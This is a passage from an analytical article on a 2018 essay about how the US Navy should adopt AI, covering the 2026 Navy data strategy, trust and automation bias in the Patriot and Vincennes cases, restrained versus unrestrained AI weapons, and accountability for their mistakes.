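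McLemore and Lauzen also warned that contractors make ethical choices without announcing them. A contractor building a ship detector has to decide how certain the program must be before it labels a boat hostile. A low threshold catches more attackers but puts more fishermen in danger. The contractor can make this choice by setting one number in the code or by using training pictures that include few fishing boats. McLemore and Lauzen wanted the Navy's own experts to set rules for such choices, because the public will hold the Navy responsible if the software goes wrong.

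In 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the US government publicly disagreed over who sets the limits on how AI is used. According to The Decoder, Anthropic insisted on limits covering fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States, and the Trump administration responded by shutting the company out of government systems. The military had reportedly used Anthropic's model, Claude, for target analysis and strike planning during the war against Iran. OpenAI soon agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It cited similar limits but relied on contract terms and technical safeguards to enforce them.

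McLemore and Lauzen worried that contractors would make choices without enough openness. Anthropic stated its limits, and the government rejected them. Their argument that whoever is accountable should set the rules favours the government here, but a company can still refuse to sell on those terms, as Google had already shown. Owning the data also gives less protection than it did with Maven, because a company trains a general language model before the Navy uses it, and no rival could rebuild that model from the Navy's files. The Navy's best protection is a second supplier and software that can work with either company's model.

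### Interfaces

An interface has to give people or other machines results they can understand in time to use them. McLemore and Lauzen devote only three sentences to interfaces and end with a warning: "Sleek interfaces may be used to mask terrible AI!" A buyer at a demonstration can't see the error rate, because a map with neat red and blue symbols looks the same whether the software identifies 95% of vessels correctly or 60%.

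A poor display can also waste good data. In the 2015 Air Operations Center test, so many tracks cluttered the shared map that operators could not monitor electronic warfare threats, and DOT&E found that the system gave too little information about the tracks' sources for anyone to clear up the clutter. A review board still recommended installing the software, partly because it was better than the version already in use. The essay's standard is low enough that this improvement made the software useful.

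Babick wants an onboard tool to show its reasoning. If it ranks a repair as urgent, the crew should see which past faults led to that ranking and how confident the program is. This matters even more for software that summarises logs, because a language model's fluent writing can hide flaws just as a sleek interface can. An officer reading a clear one-page summary of 200 pages of logs can't tell from it that the failing pump was left out, and so needs a quick way back to the original entries.

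### The 2026 strategy

The US Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026) announced a new plan for the Navy and Marine Corps, which Cao signed in July 2026. The plan is seven pages long, according to DefenseScoop's *SECNAV Hung Cao unveils plan for Navy* (2026). It centres on a cycle of five stages: collecting data, moving it, controlling who may see it, analysing it, and testing and using the results. Each stage depends on the one before, so officials can use the cycle to find where work is getting stuck, according to MeriTalk's *Navy strategy outlines roadmap to weaponize data, AI*. McLemore and Lauzen's list has much the same purpose.

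| Requirement | The essay's advice | The 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | Pay only for the data a system needs | Collect data automatically instead of discarding it |
| Communication paths and databases | Expect weak links; open up old databases | Move data over degraded links; plan better data catalogues by December 2026; automate security classification by March 2027 |
| Algorithms | Adapt free ones | Bring in at least five AI capabilities and supporting technologies by December 2026; run language models on ships |
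| Interfaces | Make results usable; distrust polish | No separate stage; service members build their own applications |

Security classification is an obstacle that McLemore and Lauzen did not mention. Wagner explained in 2025 that the rules were so numerous and contradictory that people marked everything classified to be safe, and that a language model trained on the same rules would not fix this. He wanted the Pentagon to rewrite the rules first. The plan also aims to double the number of qualified data and AI engineers by late 2029, which would give the Navy more of the in-house experts McLemore and Lauzen wanted to oversee contractors.

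The plan differs most from the essay in its emphasis on speed. Its main measure is "mean time to effect", the time between recording new data and acting on it. That suits a contest in which each side keeps adapting, but it does not measure whether the response was a good one. GovCIO Media & Research's *Navy CTO* quotes the plan's view that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. McLemore and Lauzen also wanted speed, but they were more worried about trusting AI too much.

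## Trust, accountability and the essay's reception

McLemore and Lauzen thought too much trust in AI was likely to do the Navy more harm than too little, because AI connected to weapons could do "enormous damage quickly". Staff may have hours to notice that a program has written a bad supply schedule, but only seconds to notice that it has picked a friendly aircraft as a target.

McLemore and Lauzen asked leaders to take sailors' doubts seriously instead of concluding that sailors "don't get it". They thought sailors needed to know what a system could and could not do, but did not have to be experts on algorithms. They also wanted the Navy to use benchmarks when buying AI, which would describe a "good enough, fast enough" solution in terms sailors could understand. Sailors would come to trust a system as it met those benchmarks.

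The essay gives no sample benchmark. For a program that pairs weapons with threats, the Navy might require a plan for ten threats within two seconds, with expected damage at most 5% above that of the best possible plan. An officer can judge whether that standard is good enough without knowing how the program works.

### Trust, reliability and explainability

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Reliability is how often the technology performs as expected. Explainability is how far people can understand why it produced a given result.

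A person can have any one of these without the others. Millions of people trust Google's search results without being able to explain them, and McLemore and Lauzen accepted that this may not matter much in a commercial product that works. People can also withhold full trust from a system however reliable it is. One officer told Lushenko, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

Explanations matter more at sea because an enemy can change the conditions under which a system was reliable. An officer who knows that a detector relies mainly on hull shape can guess when a disguise might fool it. But insisting on explanations limits the choice of software. Johnson and colleagues scored eight AI methods for each of the 28 steps in their account of using a weapon, partly on whether people could understand the output. Only four fairly simple statistical methods made the final list,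 which excluded neural networks, the usual technique for recognising ships in pictures. The scores were the team's judgements, not test results, so they don't show that the simpler methods would perform better in a fight.

Benchmarks have the advantage of measuring reliability directly, but they are poor at catching rare mistakes. If the Navy would accept one wrongful engagement in every 1,000 friendly contacts, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without an error to be 95% confident that a system met that standard. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials. Passing a benchmark in calm conditions could therefore lead sailors to trust a system too much, as the essay warns, unless they also learn which conditions nobody tested.

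### The Patriot shootings

McLemore later supplied the example that the 2018 essay lacked, writing with Charles Clark, a naval aviator and fellow analyst at N81. *The Devil You Know* (Clark and McLemore 2019) begins with the US Army's Patriot air defence batteries in the Iraq war. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The next day another battery targeted an American F-16, which disabled the battery's radar with a missile. About a week and a half later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

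Clark and McLemore write that the Army ran its batteries in an automated mode that let them fire without human action. After White's death, the Army required a person to give the order to fire, and the shootings of friendly aircraft stopped. This is weaker evidence that the new rule worked than it seems, because Baghdad fell about a week later and the crews had little time left to repeat the mistake.

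The British inquiry into the Tornado also found that the battery's crew launched the missile after the system classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had a chance to refuse but accepted the classification without looking for other evidence. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, or even when other evidence contradicts it. Requiring a person to approve a launch does little good if that person believes whatever the system reports.

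### The Vincennes

The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an airliner and killed 290 people. Before the captain fired, members of the crew reported that the airliner was descending towards them, as an attacking fighter might. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked it climbing.

More trust in the recorded altitude would have given the captain a reason to wait, but not proof that the aircraft was an airliner, since Aegis had not identified it as one and a fighter can climb too. Still, the case shows that people under stress can discard good information from a machine, and that the result can be much worse than the three deaths caused by the Patriots.

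McLemore and Lauzen's warning about slow manual command is another argument against their own claim. If a crew distrusts a sound defensive program and checks each of its recommendations by hand, command becomes slow again, and the Navy could lose a ship.

The record of past deaths probably understates the harm caused by distrusting machines. Investigators can easily identify a friendly aircraft that a machine helped to shoot down, but they would find it much harder to prove that a ship sank because its crew hesitated to use a program. Counting deaths therefore can't show whether too much trust or too little is worse in general.

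### Evidence on trust

Lushenko ran an experiment in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the US military draws its generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the Army was using in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features in the descriptions: the platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, oversight, and which other countries used the technology. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

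| Feature in the description | Compared with | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths | 0–2 deaths | −0.31 |
| Highest precision | Moderate precision | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy | Control shared with people | −0.09 |
| International oversight | No oversight | +0.09 |
| Collecting intelligence | Carrying out strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission | Medium contribution | +0.05 |

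On the original five-point scale, full autonomy lowered trust by about a third of a point, and the highest civilian toll lowered it by about one and a quarter points. The officers disliked full autonomy even more when the technology carried out strikes. They also trusted manually operated technology less than technology that shared control with people. Whether China or Russia had the same technology made no clear difference to their trust, which is surprising if officers expect an enemy's AI to force them to rely on their own.

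Lushenko presents the results as evidence against the view that servicemembers defer uncritically to machines, which is a stronger conclusion than the experiment supports. The officers read descriptions of how precise the technology was and how many civilians it killed. An officer on watch has to work out whether a system is right this time, without being given the answer. The experiment shows what senior officers would want from AI if they knew how well it performed, and those preferences seem sensible.

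Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, studied a task closer to the work of a ship's bridge, though their subjects were civilians. They recruited through the Antwerp Maritime Academy, and 66 of the 166 people who opened the survey finished it. About half were captains or officers of the watch, and others were students. Participants looked at still images of two developing collision risks, one simple and one crowded, then saw an AI assistant's recommendation with the factors behind it.

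The participants mostly disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or suspicious, but they were neutral about whether it was trustworthy. Trust was about the same in the crowded scene as in the simple one, and most participants said the assistant had not changed what they intended to do. When Jirak and colleagues asked about disadvantages, several participants worried that junior officers would stop thinking for themselves or never learn to judge traffic. They also mentioned faulty sensors and the jamming or faking of satellite navigation signals.

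Those worries are reasonable, but they don't show how often officers would follow bad advice. To measure automation bias, researchers have to make the machine give wrong advice some of the time, count how many people follow it, and compare them with people who had no machine. Jirak's team always showed correct advice, so someone who agreed with the assistant may have been trusting it blindly or may have read the chart correctly.

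Most of the evidence on how people respond to automation comes from civilian life. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, published in War on the Rocks, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt cite studies in which drivers paid much less attention once Tesla's Autopilot was on. They also describe drivers with anti-lock brakes who drove faster and closer to the car in front. They want the military to train operators in a system's limits, which McLemore and Lauzen also recommended in 2018, and to monitor the performance of both the operators and the machine.

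McLemore and Lauzen's example of the Boeing 737 Max shows a risk their essay missed. Faulty readings from a sensor led flight software to push two airliners into repeated dives, killing everyone aboard. The pilots fought the software, but Boeing and its regulator had trusted it too much before the aircraft entered service. Navy buyers could make the same mistake, and a sceptical crew might find out too late to correct it.

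None of this evidence comes from combat. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey does not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. An officer who would override a machine in a classroom might accept its answer when exhausted and facing incoming missiles, or might panic and ignore a correct one, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Naval exercises that secretly include false recommendations would be a better test than another survey, though they would not reproduce the fear of combat either.

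### Restrained and unrestrained AI

Clark and McLemore wanted commanders to be able to change how much freedom a system has. They proposed the term "restrained AI" for systems that the military deliberately slows so that people can understand their actions. "Unrestrained AI" may act too fast for people to follow. In their example, a carrier group commander unrestrains the ships' close-range defences in a crisis, accepting a higher risk of hitting friendly forces, and restrains them again when tension falls.

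An enemy may not slow its own systems, so a commander who keeps a defence slow enough to understand may let a faster attacker through. But if the defence runs at full speed, nobody can stop a mistake in time. Clark and McLemore noted that the Army could put its Patriots under manual control in 2003 partly because Iraq posed a limited threat.

Some invented numbers show why the threat matters so much. Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft pass a battery during a campaign. In automatic mode it shoots down one of them and misses 10% of enemy missiles. In manual mode it shoots down 0.1 friendly aircraft on average but misses 40% of the missiles. If a lost aircraft and a missile that gets through count equally, and the enemy fires m missiles, the expected losses are:

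Automatic: 1 + 0.1m

Manual: 0.1 + 0.4m

Manual and automatic control have equal expected losses when the enemy fires three missiles. Manual control is better if the enemy fires only one, with expected losses of 0.5 versus 1.1, and automatic control is better if it fires ten, with 2 versus 4.1. A commander who cares more about friendly aircraft, or who has airliners overhead, would wait for a heavier attack before switching to automatic control.

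The 2018 claim that excessive trust is the greater danger can hold on a peacetime patrol but not during a mass attack. The 2019 article improves on it by letting the answer depend on the situation. McLemore had also become more confident about what AI could do. In 2018 he and Lauzen expected AI to produce plans "comparable in quality" to the staff's. In 2019 he and Clark expected it to assign weapons, allocate frequencies and coordinate swarms "faster, better, and cheaper than any human". They added that completely trustworthy combat AI might never be possible.

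Switching between modes has its own dangers. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) examined 100 studies of autonomous ships and found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in emergencies and in handovers between people and machines. The carrier commander's order involves both an emergency and a handover. Restraining the defences again is another handover, this time to people who may not have followed what the machine was doing.

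McLemore took the idea further at a U.S. Naval War College conference in October 2019. According to the college, he said a person who understood the system would probably have to stay "in the loop" so that someone was accountable. But he also suggested that unrestrained AI might be the right choice when things were going badly and "the humans have lost situational awareness."

This is the weakest part of his argument. A commander who has lost track of the battle cannot tell whether it still resembles the conditions in which the Navy tested the system. There may be no better option at that point, but it is a bad time to decide. The Navy would do better to decide beforehand which attacks justify lifting the restraints on a defence, and to have commanders check for those attacks while they can still follow the battle.

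### Who answers for a mistake

Clark and McLemore insist that people must answer for what AI does, because a machine cannot bear moral blame for the tasks it carries out. They would hold the military operators in charge of a system responsible for its actions. Those operators, rather than the companies selling the system, would also have to state what it had been tested to do. This extends the 2018 essay's argument that the Navy must oversee its contractors.

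McLemore and Lauzen compare AI weapons with American landmines in South Korea, which lay in marked and closely watched minefields. If a mine hurt the wrong person, the military could identify who was in charge. The comparison works for responsibility but less well for control, because a mine stays where somebody put it, while a drone may meet a fishing boat that its commander did not know was there.

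After an accident, Clark and McLemore would have investigators ask whether the commander used the appropriate AI, whether the crew used it correctly in suitable circumstances, and whether the AI behaved unexpectedly. If a ship's defences hit a friendly helicopter, for example, the commander may have chosen a program meant for open ocean while operating near a busy coast. The crew may have ignored the approved procedures, or the program may have had a fault that testing missed.

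Responsibility is hard to assign when a fault is hidden, because blaming a commander for something nobody could have known seems unfair. It would be fairer to hold the commander responsible for deciding to lift the system's restraints, given what was known about its limits, and to hold the people who tested and approved the system responsible for missing the fault. This requires records good enough to reconstruct the machine's decisions. Zhang and colleagues point out that accountability becomes difficult when the people responsible cannot explain what an automated system did.

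Clark and McLemore ask how people can remain accountable for weapons that act faster than anyone can understand. Training, clear authority and investigations help, but they take place before or after a weapon fires, so accountability for an unrestrained weapon cannot include control over each shot.

### The book chapter and its reviewers

The 2019 article drew on a chapter that Clark and McLemore were writing. Tangredi and Galdorisi (2021) published the chapter in *AI at War* as "Practical Applications of Naval AI". In a review reproduced on vLex's *AI at War* page, National Defense magazine agreed with the chapter that the term "artificial intelligence" is misleading, since algorithms only emulate human intelligence. The review also quoted the warning that imperfect AI "remains a persistent danger to its users as well as its opponents".

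Hoffman (2022), reviewing the book for Joint Force Quarterly, called it the most important book on the subject since Paul Scharre's *Army of None*. He wrote that every chapter had merit but named three others as the best. In one of them, Glenney and Adam Aycock reject the idea that AI's victories in chess, Go and poker carry over to war, where every side can change the rules. Their argument is a serious objection to the 2018 essay's use of poker, although the passages Hoffman quotes do not mention the essay.

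### Citations and replies

Few other writers appear to have discussed the 2018 essay, and no published rebuttal is known. Several works that might have cited it do not, including Heller's 2019 article on near-term naval uses of AI and Hong's 2020 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Automation and Artificial Intelligence for Naval ISR*, which compares how the American and Chinese navies have adopted AI for intelligence and surveillance.

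*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Methods for Use in Kill Chain Functions* (Burns, Collier and colleagues, 2021) does not cite the essay either, though the report covers AI in naval weapons decisions and comes from the school where McLemore had taught. Nor does the article by Johnson and colleagues, but it grew out of the Burns report and shares its authors, so it hardly counts as a separate case.

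These few works don't prove that nobody used the essay. Other theses or official reports may cite it, and officers can act on an argument without citing it in print. McLemore's later conference talk and book chapter don't show that the essay was used, since his work at N81 could have earned him both invitations.
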